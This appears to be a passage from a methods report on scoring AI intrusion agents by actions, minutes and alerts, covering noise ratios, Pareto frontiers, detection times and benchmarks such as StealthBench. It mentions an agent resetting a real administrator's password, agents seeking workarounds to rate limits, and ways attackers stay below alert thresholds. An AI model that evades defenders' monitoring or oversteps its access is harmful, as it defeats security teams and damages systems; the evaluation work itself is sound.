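No model exceeds 54% on the paper's main measure. The models had different numbers of runs, and the extra runs weren't spread evenly over the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had ten runs on each of the five tasks it always passed and only five to nine on each of the seven it never passed. Dawson and Wood say the unequal numbers of runs don't bias the comparison because each rate uses the model's own total, but weighting the tasks equally lowers Claude Opus 4.8's result to 45.0% and moves Nemotron 3 Ultra from fifth place to fourth. The comparison also doesn't cover the newest models. It leaves out Claude Opus 5, which refused the tasks.

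The task affects the results more than the model does. On one task, agents succeeded in 70.4% of runs but never passed the judges. On another, which had a natural solution that happened to be acceptable, every run succeeded and passed. An average over such tasks depends heavily on which ones the evaluators include.

The judges mostly agreed. They were unanimous on 87.9% of the 770 runs with complete verdicts, and each pair agreed on 90% to 94%. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.834. Dawson and Wood say in their introduction that the judges diverge on noise, but they don't report agreement on noise separately. It may well be lower than overall agreement, because the split verdicts typically concerned activity that one judge could call reasonable exploration and another could call noisy.

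Agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. All three were also among the agents under test, and models with similar training may share blind spots. No human expert checked the verdicts, and no detection system monitored the runs. Someone could test the ratings by having the panel judge runs from a network with sensors and comparing the scores with the alerts. Until then, nobody knows how well a low rating predicts that defenders would notice.

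The verdicts also cover much more than noise. Only two of the six groups of criteria, setting off monitoring systems and doing unnecessary things, count as noise in this report. The others include leaking passwords and damaging the target. In one run, the judges failed GPT-5.6 Sol for resetting a real administrator's password when it could have used an account of its own. That is a good reason to mark an agent down, but an alert count might not include the reset.

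A rating is therefore a poor edge weight. It applies to the whole run and has no unit, so evaluators can't add ratings along a route or say that 0.4 is twice as quiet as 0.2. It works better as a pass-or-fail result reported beside the cost ratio. Its advantage is its low price, since 2,310 verdicts cost $62.30, or less than three cents each.

### When the quietest route raises no alerts

If some route to the goal sets off no alerts, C\* is 0 and the cost ratio is undefined. This could easily happen in a range like StealthCup's, where a third of the techniques set off no alerts. The efficiency score doesn't help, because it is 0 for an agent that sets off one alert (0 ÷ 1), for one that sets off a thousand, and for one that never reaches the goal.

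A common way to avoid dividing by zero is to add 1 to both totals, but this also changes ratios that were already defined. In the example network, X's ratio falls from 12 ÷ 2 = 6.0 to 13 ÷ 3 = 4.3. The constant is also arbitrary, and it almost entirely determines the result when the minimum is 0.

| Constant added | X's ratio when the minimum is 2 | X's ratio if the minimum were 0 |
|---|---|---|
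| 0 | 6.0 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 121 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the constant. If evaluators multiplied all the StealthCup weights by ten, adding 1 would matter a tenth as much, even though the attacks and the alerts were the same.

Reporting the difference, C − C\*, is better. X set off 10 more alerts than necessary, W set off 5 more, Z set off 1 more and Y set off no extra alerts. The difference is defined whatever the minimum is, and adding a constant to both totals doesn't change it. It has a unit, so a reader needs to know the sensors and the weights, but that was already true of the ratio. For probabilities, the difference is in percentage points, such as 75% − 19% = 56 points.

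Dijkstra's algorithm still works with zero weights, but several routes may tie for the minimum, and some may include silent steps that achieve nothing. StealthCup broke ties by the number of machines a team had accessed, then by its footprint on the network, then by time. Evaluators can similarly break ties by choosing the route with the fewest actions.

Evaluators should also check whether an estimated weight of 0 is accurate. If a step raises no alert in 20 independent trials, its true probability of detection could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. A route of five such steps could then have a detection probability of more than 50%, even though every edge has an estimated weight of 0.

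### Ranges with and without defenders

In a range with no sensors, no agent sets off alerts, so a count of zero doesn't mean the agent was quiet. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that traditional tests represent defensive monitoring poorly and described AISI's work on ranges with defensive tools. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still listed active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for alerts as missing from its ranges. Results from those ranges can support a ratio for actions or minutes, but not for alerts.

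Evaluators can count alerts on a range like Zero Energy, where nobody responds to them. The count measures how noisy the agent is when alerts have no consequences, and the agent might behave differently if an alert could end its attack. Its behavior might also depend on what the evaluators told it about stealth.

StealthCup also switched off anything that would block an attack, but its scoring gave the teams a reason to avoid alerts. Without blocking, noise is easier to measure separately. When defenders block steps, a noisy agent has to repeat work or take a longer route, so part of its noise is counted as extra actions and minutes.

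When a network has active defenders, another measure is the time until they first notice the attacker. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments in which Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network and an AI agent defended it. When the defender noticed anything, its first alert or response came between 8 minutes and about 2 hours after the attacker's first action.

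The time to detection varied widely with the defender. On the same company network, with the attacker imitating the same hacking group, one defender model noticed the attack after 21 minutes and another never did. When the attacker imitated a different group, the first model took 30 minutes and the second took 8. Each combination had only one run, so chance could explain some of these differences. Still, time to detection doesn't measure the attacker alone, so evaluators need to keep the defender fixed when they compare agents.

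Runs in which the defender never notices the attack have no detection time, but leaving them out discards the quietest attacks. In the five runs with the second defender on the company network, the defender detected three attacks, after 8 minutes, 35 minutes and about 2 hours, and missed the other two. The median of the three recorded times is 35 minutes. Counting the two undetected runs as longer than any recorded time raises the median to about 2 hours, which is a fairer summary.

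Time to detection doesn't add up along a route either, since only the earliest detection counts. Balassone and colleagues point out that it was also a poor guide to the outcome. The attack that a defender noticed fastest, after 8 minutes, went on to compromise every machine on the network. Defenders must notice an attack to respond to it, but a noise measure doesn't show whether their response would work.

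## Judging an agent on several costs at once

On the example network, a different agent ranks first depending on whether evaluators count actions, minutes or alerts. To combine all three into one ranking, evaluators have to decide how many actions and how many minutes are equivalent to one alert, or accept that some agents will be left unranked.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Some routes can be compared without deciding how much each cost matters. One route dominates another if it is no worse on any cost and better on at least one. Anyone who wants low costs would prefer the dominating route. The Pareto frontier is the set of routes that no other route dominates.

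The table repeats the costs of the four routes and adds what agent V spent when it took Y's route wastefully.

| | Actions | Minutes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Y | 14 | 80 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 90 | 3 |
| W | 13 | 70 | 7 |
| V | 21 | 120 | 6 |

All four routes are on the frontier. W's route is there despite cost ratios of 3.25, 2.33 and 3.50, because the three minimums belong to three different routes and each of those is worse than W's on some cost. X's is noisier, and Y's and Z's are slower. V is not on the frontier, because Y did better on every cost.

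The frontier depends on which costs evaluators include. If they leave out actions, Y's route dominates Z's because it takes 80 minutes instead of 90 and sets off 2 alerts instead of 3. If they include only minutes and the difficulty of the hardest step, W's route dominates Y's because both have a hardest step of difficulty 3 and W's is ten minutes faster.

Dominance depends only on the order of the totals, not on how far apart they are. If evaluators replace alert counts with a probability of detection that rises with every alert, all the noise ratios change, but the same routes stay on the frontier.

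Sometimes one agent does better on every cost being compared, so there is no need to weigh one cost against another. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra had a lower median than GPT-6 Astra for both time and money, so it dominates the older model on those two medians. GPT-6 Astra could still do better on a third cost, such as alerts.

### Finding every undominated route

Running Dijkstra's algorithm once for each cost finds the routes of X, Y and Z but never W's, which isn't the lowest on any single cost. To find W's route, an algorithm has to track several costs at once. Hansen adapted Dijkstra's algorithm to two costs in 1980, and Martins (1984), in *On a multicriteria shortest path problem*, extended it to more. Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Search*, count both among the early works that most modern algorithms build on.

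*Analysis of FPTASes for the Multi-Objective Shortest Path Problem* (Breugem, Dollevoet and van den Heuvel, 2016) describes one such label-setting algorithm. A label records one way of reaching a position and its total for each cost. In each round, the algorithm takes the temporary label with the lowest first cost, using the second cost to break ties, and makes it permanent. It then extends that label along every step from that position. It discards a new label if another label at the same position dominates it, and deletes any temporary label there that the new one dominates.

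On the example network, with minutes first and alerts second, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Label made permanent | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (0, 0) | A (10, 6), B (30, 1), C (60, 0) |
| 2 | A (10, 6) | B (20, 6), G (30, 12) |
| 3 | B (20, 6) | G (70, 7) |
| 4 | B (30, 1) | G (80, 2) |
| 5 | G (30, 12) | none |
| 6 | C (60, 0) | G (90, 3), discarded |
| 7 | G (70, 7) | none |
| 8 | G (80, 2) | none |

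The important difference from Dijkstra's algorithm is in round 2, where Dijkstra's would replace the 30-minute way of reaching B with the 20-minute way. The label-setting algorithm keeps both, because the slower way sets off 1 alert instead of 6. In round 4, the slower way leads to Y's route. In round 6, the algorithm discards Z's route because Y's dominates it. If the labels also included actions, the algorithm would keep Z's route, with its total of 4 actions.

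Permanent labels, like final estimates in Dijkstra's algorithm, stay valid because steps never reduce a cost. Label-correcting algorithms process labels in a simpler order without this guarantee, so they sometimes have to delete a label they have already used. *Tree-Deletion Pruning in Label-Correcting Algorithms for the Multiobjective Shortest Path Problem* (2016) reports that they still do better in many studies, and that nobody is sure why.

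### How large the frontier can become

The number of undominated routes can grow exponentially with the number of positions. Breugem and colleagues credit Hansen with a two-cost network of n positions that has 2^(n/2) undominated routes, and they construct one that has 2^(n−2). In their network, a route can include or skip each position between the start and the goal. Including position j adds 2^(j−1) to the first cost, and skipping it adds the same amount to the second. The two costs therefore add up to the same total on every route, so a route that is lower on one must be higher on the other. With 22 positions, the network has more than a million routes, all of them undominated.

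This construction needs costs that double from one position to the next, which real steps are unlikely to have. Whole-number costs also limit the size of the frontier, because if two routes set off the same number of alerts, the slower one is dominated. A graph whose routes set off between 0 and 50 alerts can therefore have at most 51 combinations of minutes and alerts on its frontier, though a third cost allows many more.

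The frontier can be too large to work with. Salzman and colleagues mention road networks with thousands of undominated routes, a list nobody would want to read even if they could compute it. In such cases, evaluators can compute an approximate frontier. For a chosen tolerance ε, this is a set of routes that includes, for every route in the graph, one that costs at most 1 + ε times as much on every measure. An approximate frontier may leave out the exact optimum, and Breugem and colleagues show that it can consist entirely of dominated routes.

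### Setting an exchange rate

Suppose evaluators decide that one alert is as bad as k extra minutes. Each edge's weight is then its minutes plus k times its alerts, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest route. X's route costs 30 + 12k and Y's costs 80 + 2k, so they tie when k is 5, with X's the cheapest route below that value and Y's the cheapest above it. The table shows the cost ratios for three values of k.

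| Agent | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Y | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| W | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| V | 2.44 | 1.67 | 1.80 |

W's route is not the cheapest at any value of k, because it beats X's only when k is above 8 and Y's only when k is below 2. On a chart of minutes against alerts, the straight line from X to Y passes through 55 minutes at 7 alerts. W's route lies above that line, at 70 minutes for the same 7 alerts. W's route is still never the cheapest when actions are counted too, because the average of X's and Y's routes is 10 actions, 55 minutes and 7 alerts, which is no worse than W's route on any cost.

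*Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) uses the term "unsupported" for points like W's, which are undominated but not optimal under any weights. Evaluators who use an exchange rate can therefore miss part of the frontier, however many values of k they try. *An interactive bi-objective shortest path approach* describes a procedure that looks for unsupported routes by examining the second-cheapest route, the third-cheapest and so on.

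Missing W's route is harmless if the exchange rate really is constant, because a better route always exists in that case. But a constant rate means the twelfth alert matters exactly as much as the first, which is wrong if defenders respond only after several alerts.

The larger difficulty is knowing what k should be. Salzman and colleagues point out that a weighted sum requires reliable information about which trade-offs are acceptable, and that this information is often missing. Evaluators who can't defend a particular value of k can publish the value at which the ranking changes. Readers can then apply their own judgement to a result such as "X beats Y unless an alert is worth more than five minutes".

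Averaging several cost ratios also sets an exchange rate, but implicitly. In the example, an extra minute adds 1/30 to the minutes ratio and an extra alert adds 1/2 to the alerts ratio, so the average treats one alert as equal to 15 minutes. If someone found a route with only one alert, the rate would rise to 30 minutes per alert, even though nobody's priorities had changed.

### Setting a limit

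Evaluators can also limit one cost and minimise another. If they allow at most 8 alerts, they rule out X's route, and W's is the fastest of the rest.

| Alerts allowed | Fastest route | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | X | 30 |
| 7 to 11 | W | 70 |
| 2 to 6 | Y | 80 |
| 0 or 1 | none | |

Each route on the frontier for minutes and alerts is the fastest under some limit on alerts, so this method can find the routes that an exchange rate misses. The label-setting algorithm only needs to discard every label that exceeds a given limit to find the fastest route under it.

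With a limit of 8 alerts, W's ratio for minutes is 1.00, Y's is 80 ÷ 70 = 1.14, Z's is 1.29 and V's is 1.71. X exceeds the limit, so it fails even though it finished in less than half of W's time.

The result can change abruptly at the limit. Two accidental alerts would have taken W from 7 to 9 and turned a perfect run into a failure. Lowering the limit from 8 to 6 would also fail W and give Y the perfect ratio instead. Up to the limit, noise doesn't affect the score, so an agent that sets off 8 alerts scores the same as an equally fast one that sets off none.

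A limit makes most sense when it reflects something real, such as the number of alerts at which the defenders would disconnect the network. Evaluators also have to tell the agents about the limit before the run, because an agent that doesn't know about it has no reason to avoid X's route.

### The worst single ratio

Another approach is to compute the cost ratio for each cost separately and keep only the highest. It needs no exchange rate or limit, and the units don't matter.

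| Agent | Worst single ratio | Cost responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 3.00 | Minutes |
| Y | 3.50 | Actions |
| W | 3.50 | Alerts |
| V | 5.25 | Actions |
| X | 6.00 | Alerts |

This measure favours agents that don't do very badly on any one cost, which may be what a reader wants. But a perfect score of 1.00 would require a route that takes 4 actions and 30 minutes and sets off 2 alerts, and the network has no such route. Z's score of 3.00 is the best any route can get. Z could have finished in a third of the time, but only by taking two more actions and setting off nine more alerts.

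The order of the other agents is also questionable. V ranks above X, even though V wasted effort on every cost and X carried out an undominated route without error. Y and W tie at 3.50, although Y's ratio for alerts is perfect and W has no ratio below 2. The measure uses only one number from each agent.

### The frontier ratio

The worst single ratio compares an agent with several routes at once, taking the best feature of each. The frontier ratio compares it with one real route at a time. It is the largest factor by which some reference route undercuts the agent on every cost at once:

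F = maxᵣ minᵢ Cᵢ / cᵢ(r)

Here Cᵢ is the agent's total for cost i, and cᵢ(r) is reference route r's total for the same cost. For each route, evaluators divide each of the agent's totals by the route's total for the same cost and keep the smallest quotient. They then take the largest of these quotients across all the routes. The calculation for agent V follows.

| Reference route | Actions | Minutes | Alerts | Smallest |
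|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Z | 5.25 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| W | 1.62 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

V's frontier ratio is therefore 1.50, much lower than its single-cost ratios of 5.25, 4.00 and 3.00. Y's route would have cut each of V's costs by at least a third, and no other route would have cut all of them by more than a third. X, Y, Z and W each have a frontier ratio of exactly 1, because no route beats any of them on every cost.

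Each of V's costs is at least 1.5 times that of Y's route, so V's combined cost is at least 1.5 times the minimum, whatever exchange rates an evaluator uses. The ratio also works for routes that set off no alerts, which make the ordinary ratio for alerts undefined. If the agent set off alerts and the route didn't, the quotient for alerts is infinite, so the smallest quotient comes from the other costs. Evaluators can also use an approximate frontier, and with a tolerance of 5% the computed ratio is at most 5% too low.

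Economists have used a closely related measure since 1957, when Michael Farrell proposed a way to compare producers that use several inputs. *Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) describes his technical efficiency as the inputs needed at best practice divided by the inputs actually used, with the proportions between inputs held fixed. Two-thirds of V's costs is 14 actions, 80 minutes and 4 alerts. Y's route stays within these amounts, with two alerts to spare, and no route stays within a smaller fraction of V's costs. V's efficiency is therefore 0.67, the inverse of 1.50.

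Farrell's own frontier is more demanding because it is convex and so includes mixtures of producers. A mixture of 40% X's route and 60% Y's averages 60 minutes and 6 alerts, compared with 70 minutes and 7 alerts for W, so W's ratio is 1.17. In general, an agent's ratio against the convex frontier is its lowest ratio under any exchange rate between minutes and alerts. For W, that lowest ratio is in the column for k = 5.

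The frontier ratio is also related to the epsilon indicator, which *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) uses to compare sets of solutions found by different optimisation programs. The indicator is the smallest factor that can multiply the costs in set B so that, for every solution in B, some solution in A is at least as good on every cost. If A is the set of reference routes and B is agent V, the indicator is 0.67, the inverse of the frontier ratio. If A is agent V and B is the reference set, it is 5.25, the worst single ratio. With only one cost, it is the ordinary ratio between the two.

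One of the frontier ratio's three serious weaknesses is that it can't rank undominated agents. X, Y, Z and W all tie, so the ratio doesn't help a reader choose between them.

The frontier ratio can also hide waste. Suppose an agent takes Y's route and sets off only the necessary 2 alerts, but uses 28 actions and 160 minutes, twice what the route requires of each. Its quotients against Y's route are 2 for actions, 2 for minutes and 1 for alerts, so its frontier ratio is 1.00. Y's route dominates this agent even though it sets off just as many alerts. Evaluators should therefore check for dominance separately and not treat a ratio of 1 as proof that an agent is on the frontier.

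The third weakness is that the ratio can become more lenient as evaluators add costs. Each new cost adds another quotient to take the minimum over, which can lower the minimum but never raise it.

| Costs included | V's frontier ratio |
|---|---|
| Actions | 5.25 |
| Actions, minutes | 3.50 |
| Actions, minutes, alerts | 1.50 |
| Actions, minutes, alerts, difficulty | 1.00 |

Adding difficulty removes the rest of V's penalty because no route is easier than the one V took. V's behavior is the same in all four rows. Anyone who wants an agent to look efficient can keep adding costs until it does well on one of them, so evaluators should choose the costs before they see the results. The worst single ratio has the opposite bias, since an extra cost can raise it but never lower it.

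Evaluators need to look at the separate costs, whatever formula combines them. Zitzler and colleagues prove that it takes at least as many scores as costs to show whether one solution is at least as good as another on every cost, so a single number for three costs always loses some of that information.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume can rank agents that the frontier ratio leaves tied. Evaluators choose a reference point, made up of a bad value for each cost, and measure the size of the region between that point and the agent's result. A larger region is better. For two costs, the region is a rectangle. With a reference point of 100 minutes and 15 alerts, X, at 30 minutes and 12 alerts, scores (100 − 30) × (15 − 12) = 210.

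*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) attributes much of hypervolume's popularity to the fact that a set of solutions always scores higher than any set it dominates. No other common indicator had this property at the time. But when neither agent dominates the other, their ranking can depend on the choice of reference point.

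| Reference point | X | Y | Z | W | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 minutes, 13 alerts | 55 | 55 | 0 | 90 | W |
| 100 minutes, 15 alerts | 210 | 260 | 120 | 240 | Y |
| 100 minutes, 20 alerts | 560 | 360 | 170 | 390 | X |

Each of the three routes on the frontier for minutes and alerts comes first in one row. The reference point in the first row follows a standard rule, given in *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which takes the worst value of each cost among a set of undominated solutions and adds a tenth of the range. For the routes of X, Y and W, this gives 85 minutes and 13 alerts. The point is then only slightly beyond the slowest route in minutes and the noisiest route in alerts, so both get thin rectangles, and W comes first with neither the fewest minutes nor the fewest alerts.

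V scores 0 in every row because its 120 minutes lie beyond all three reference points. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes the same problem when some algorithms are much worse than others. Moving the reference point further out gives the weak algorithms a score above 0, but it can change the order of the strong ones. In *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of solutions scores 44 to another's 40 with one reference point, but 48 to its 49 with a different one.

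Hypervolume is more useful for judging a set of runs. Suppose an agent takes X's route in one run and Y's in another, which suggests that it can be either fast or quiet. With the reference point at 100 minutes and 15 alerts, the two rectangles cover 410 units, counting their overlap once. The whole frontier covers 460, so the agent covers 89% of it. An agent that takes Y's route every time covers only 57%. Extra runs can raise this figure but never lower it, so comparing two agents is fair only if they have the same number of runs.

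### Frontiers in attack trees

Security researchers use Pareto frontiers to study a system's weaknesses, usually without any particular attacker in mind. Many work with attack trees, in which the attacker's goal is at the top, basic steps are at the bottom, and each node in between requires either all or any one of the nodes directly below it.

*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) weighs the cost of an attack against the damage it does. In its example, an attacker can stop a factory with a cyberattack, or by forcing a door and destroying a robot. These three steps allow eight combinations, including doing nothing. Four are undominated, meaning that no other combination is better on cost or damage without being worse on the other.

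| Attack | Cost | Damage (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 200 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | 210 |
| Forced door and destroyed robot | 5 | 310 |

From the table, the factory's owner can read the worst damage an attacker with a given budget could do, such as $210,000 for a budget of 4. The owner can also find the smallest budget that would let an attacker exceed a given amount of damage. Each calculation sets a limit on one quantity and optimises the other.

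Forcing the door does $10,000 of damage even if the attacker never stops production. Earlier methods for computing attack-tree frontiers considered only attacks that reach the top of the tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga also include attacks that fall short of the top, because an attacker who fails can still do harm. A failed agent run can do harm too.

Damage below the top also makes the frontier harder to compute. An attack that is dominated at one node may do more damage further up, so an algorithm that works upwards can't safely discard every dominated attack at each node. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore also record whether each attack has reached the current node, and discard an attack only if another is at least as good in that respect too. In their experiments, this method cut the computation from hours to less than 0.1 seconds.

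This method is exact only if no step serves two branches. Otherwise it counts shared steps twice, the same error that inflated the total for the attack through host H. For graphs with shared steps, they translate the problem into linear equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns and solve it with existing software. They left open the case where steps are shared and can also fail. Evaluators whose reference graph has steps with several preconditions need a method of this kind, because the label-setting algorithm only handles attacks that are a single path.

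Other studies put different quantities on the axes. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) weighs an attack's probability of success against its cost, for systems whose parts can also fail by chance. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) compares the defender's spending with what the attacker then has to spend. Its frontier would help an owner decide which defences to buy, but it couldn't be used to grade an attacker, because the attacker doesn't choose the defender's budget.

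### Frontiers in agent benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI agents mostly use frontiers to compare accuracy with cost. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) summarises an argument by Kapoor and others for reporting both. They argue that if only accuracy counts, developers can pursue tiny gains with unlimited calls to the model.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 21,730 agent runs, using 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks tested programming, web navigation, science and customer service, but not cybersecurity. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and the most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine. On one web benchmark, two combinations of model and agent software differed by only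 two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

The models are well out of date, but the results still show how much the choice of cost matters. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when cost meant tokens, but for only one when it meant dollars. A model can also join or leave the dollar frontier without any change in what it does, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release. Kapoor and colleagues left out elapsed time because they ran many agents in parallel, and providers' rate limits could have distorted the measurements.

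They drew their frontier as a convex hull, which connects the best agents with straight lines and excludes anything below those lines. They did this because a user can split tasks between two agents at random, for instance 30% to one and 70% to the other, and so get any average in between. This is reasonable for comparing average results over many similar attacks. In the example network, the hull would exclude W, because mixing X's and Y's routes gives better averages. But each intrusion would still take either 30 minutes with 12 alerts or 80 minutes with 2. An attacker with one attempt, 75 minutes and a limit of 8 alerts could use only W's route, so the ordinary frontier is better for a single attack.

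A benchmark's frontier also depends on which agents took part, so a new entrant can push an old one off it, and an agent on it may still be far from the best possible. *AstaBench* (2025), which tests agents on scientific research, likewise draws its frontier through the best agents tested at each cost. If a reference graph is complete, its frontier shows the best possible routes, whether or not any agent took them.

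Even the benchmark kind of frontier requires cost data, and some leaderboards don't publish enough of it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) collected results for 101 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, each attempted five times. The leaderboard gave success rates but not records detailed enough to track the cost of each run. Evaluators can't reconstruct those costs from the success rates, so while the agents are running they have to log every cost they might later want to compare.

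## Comparing agents and reporting the result

One agent can have a lower cost ratio than another because its instructions were clearer, because an edge weight is wrong, or because it was lucky. Evaluators should rule out these explanations before they call that agent more efficient.

### Instructions to the agent

An agent whose instructions mention only the goal has no reason to prefer a quiet route. If it sets off six times as many alerts as necessary, that ratio measures its default behavior rather than its ability to avoid alerts.

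Dawson and Wood designed StealthBench to test default behaviour. Their prompt asks the agent to investigate the target and write a secret string to a file, and doesn't mention stealth. They say the agents behind the original real-world mistakes made them even when instructed otherwise, but the benchmark doesn't test whether instructions help. They also concede that they can't separate the effect of a model's training from that of the prompt or the harness. For instance, the harness stopped every command after 30 seconds, but some of the targets' rate limits required a 60-second wait. This made waiting awkward and may have encouraged agents to look for workarounds.

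Evaluators can learn more by running each agent under several instructions. Suppose agents P and Q waste nothing on the example network and choose these routes.

| Instruction | P goes through | Q goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Reach G | A | A |
| Reach G in as few actions as possible | C | A |
| Reach G as fast as possible | A | A |
| Reach G with as few alerts as possible | B | A |

Under the first instruction, both agents have a ratio of 6.00 for alerts. Under the last, P's ratio is 1.00 and Q's is still 6.00. Q may have ignored the instruction, misjudged which route was quiet, or been unable to complete the route through B. Evaluators can check whether Q is able to complete that route by telling it to go through B.

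Evaluators should rank agents on a cost using the runs in which they asked for that cost to be low. Those runs also matter more to a defender, because an attacker can ask for the same thing. The instruction should name the cost the evaluators will measure. In one StealthBench run, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but it meant saving its limited supply of requests.

Evaluators can also give agents the weights. In *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025), agents plan travel at the lowest total cost, using tools whose prices they can see. GPT-5, now an old model, found the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Its average excess cost on the five-step tasks fell from 0.060 to 0.002 when Qian and colleagues left out runs with repeated or extra calls, so nearly all the excess came from those runs rather than from the choice of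 route. An intrusion agent that isn't given the weights has to estimate them too, which is a harder test, so evaluators should report whether the agent had them.

The available tools also affect an agent's results. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4% when its list of tools included irrelevant ones and it had to plan the whole task in advance.

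A change of route may also be due to chance. Suppose an agent goes through B in 2 of 5 runs under the plain instruction and in 4 of 5 when asked for few alerts. If the request for few alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about half the time.

Testing each agent with several instructions is expensive. Four instructions with five runs each make 20 runs per agent, which would cost $3,360 and take 308 hours at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time per run on Zero Energy. *From Controlled to the Wild* recommends using past results to pick a cheaper subset of targets whose scores closely track those of the full set. Evaluators could test the extra instructions on such a subset, and occasionally on the full set.

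### Errors in the edge weights

Suppose the reference graph lists the step from S to C as 2 actions, but it actually takes 5. The route through C then takes 7 actions, and the route through A takes the fewest actions.

| Agent | Route cost before | Ratio before | Route cost after | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1.50 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Y | 14 | 3.50 | 14 | 2.33 |
| Z | 4 | 1.00 | 7 | 1.17 |
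| W | 13 | 3.25 | 13 | 2.17 |

X replaces Z in first place and Y's ratio falls by a third, though no agent did anything different.

These ratios are calculated from the graph's values for the steps in each agent's route. Comparing Z's log with the graph would expose the error. However, logs can't reveal an error in a step that no agent took, or in a difficulty score, because they don't measure difficulty separately.

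Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, make the same reservation about their own method for choosing defences on attack graphs. They call a solution optimal only under the specified graph and its assumed parameters. Evaluators can show how much the assumptions matter by redrawing the weights:

1. Give every step a plausible range, based on repeated trials or on the disagreement between judges.
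2. Draw one value for each step from its range.
3. Use those values to price both the agents' routes and the cheapest route.
4. Record the ranking, repeat a few thousand times, and report how often each agent comes first.

On a small network, evaluators can go through every combination instead. Suppose the steps from S to A and from A to G each take 2 to 4 actions, the step from S to C takes 2 to 5, and the step from C to G takes 1 to 3, with every whole number equally likely. Of the 108 combinations, Z's route takes the fewest actions in 54 (50%), X's does in 32 (30%), and they tie in 22 (20%). Y and W never lead, even if the action counts for the remaining steps are off by one. A fair summary would say that Z probably took the route with the fewest actions and X may have, rather than only giving Z a ratio of 1.00.

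Drawing each step separately assumes that the errors are unrelated. If one cause affects several steps, such as a judge who scores everything too high, evaluators should draw its effect once and apply it to all of those steps.

Knowing which weights matter most also helps. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) describes a test that varies one starting probability at a time and holds the others fixed. Some of these probabilities barely affect the attacker's chance of reaching the goal. When routes in the example network are compared by number of actions, only the step from S to C or the step from C to G can make a different route the cheapest on its own, and it would have to take more than two extra actions. Evaluators with time for only a few trials should start with those two steps.

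Sometimes evaluators know too little to say how likely each value is. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) calls accurate values a key bottleneck and replaces them with fuzzy numbers, which record how plausible each value is without treating plausibility as a probability. Its fast method works on tree-shaped graphs, so it wouldn't cover a network where two routes share a step.

Exchange rates between costs are uncertain too. Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis, a similar method for decisions with several criteria, draws the importance of each criterion at random and calculates how often each option takes each rank. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) calls this frequency the rank acceptability index. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes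 a version that also allows for uncertain data, so evaluators can redraw edge weights and exchange rates together.

The percentages depend on the distribution from which the evaluators draw the value of an alert. Suppose one alert is worth between 1 and 25 minutes, and X has the lowest combined cost below 5 minutes per alert and Y above it. If every value in the range is equally likely, X leads in 17% of draws. If every doubling is equally likely, so that 1 to 2 minutes is as likely as 2 to 4, X leads in 50%. The 5-minute threshold is the same in both cases, so it belongs in the report next to any percentage.

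Evaluators who ask a language model to estimate weights or rate routes should hide the agents' names and any flattering labels. Malacaria and Zhang found that models rated a poor defence strategy much higher when it was labelled "optimal", and that small prompt edits could change their rankings.

### Differences due to chance

An agent's cost varies from run to run, so two equally good agents will rarely have the same average cost. A bootstrap estimates how much of a difference could be luck. If an agent has ten runs, evaluators draw ten at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the result. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval.

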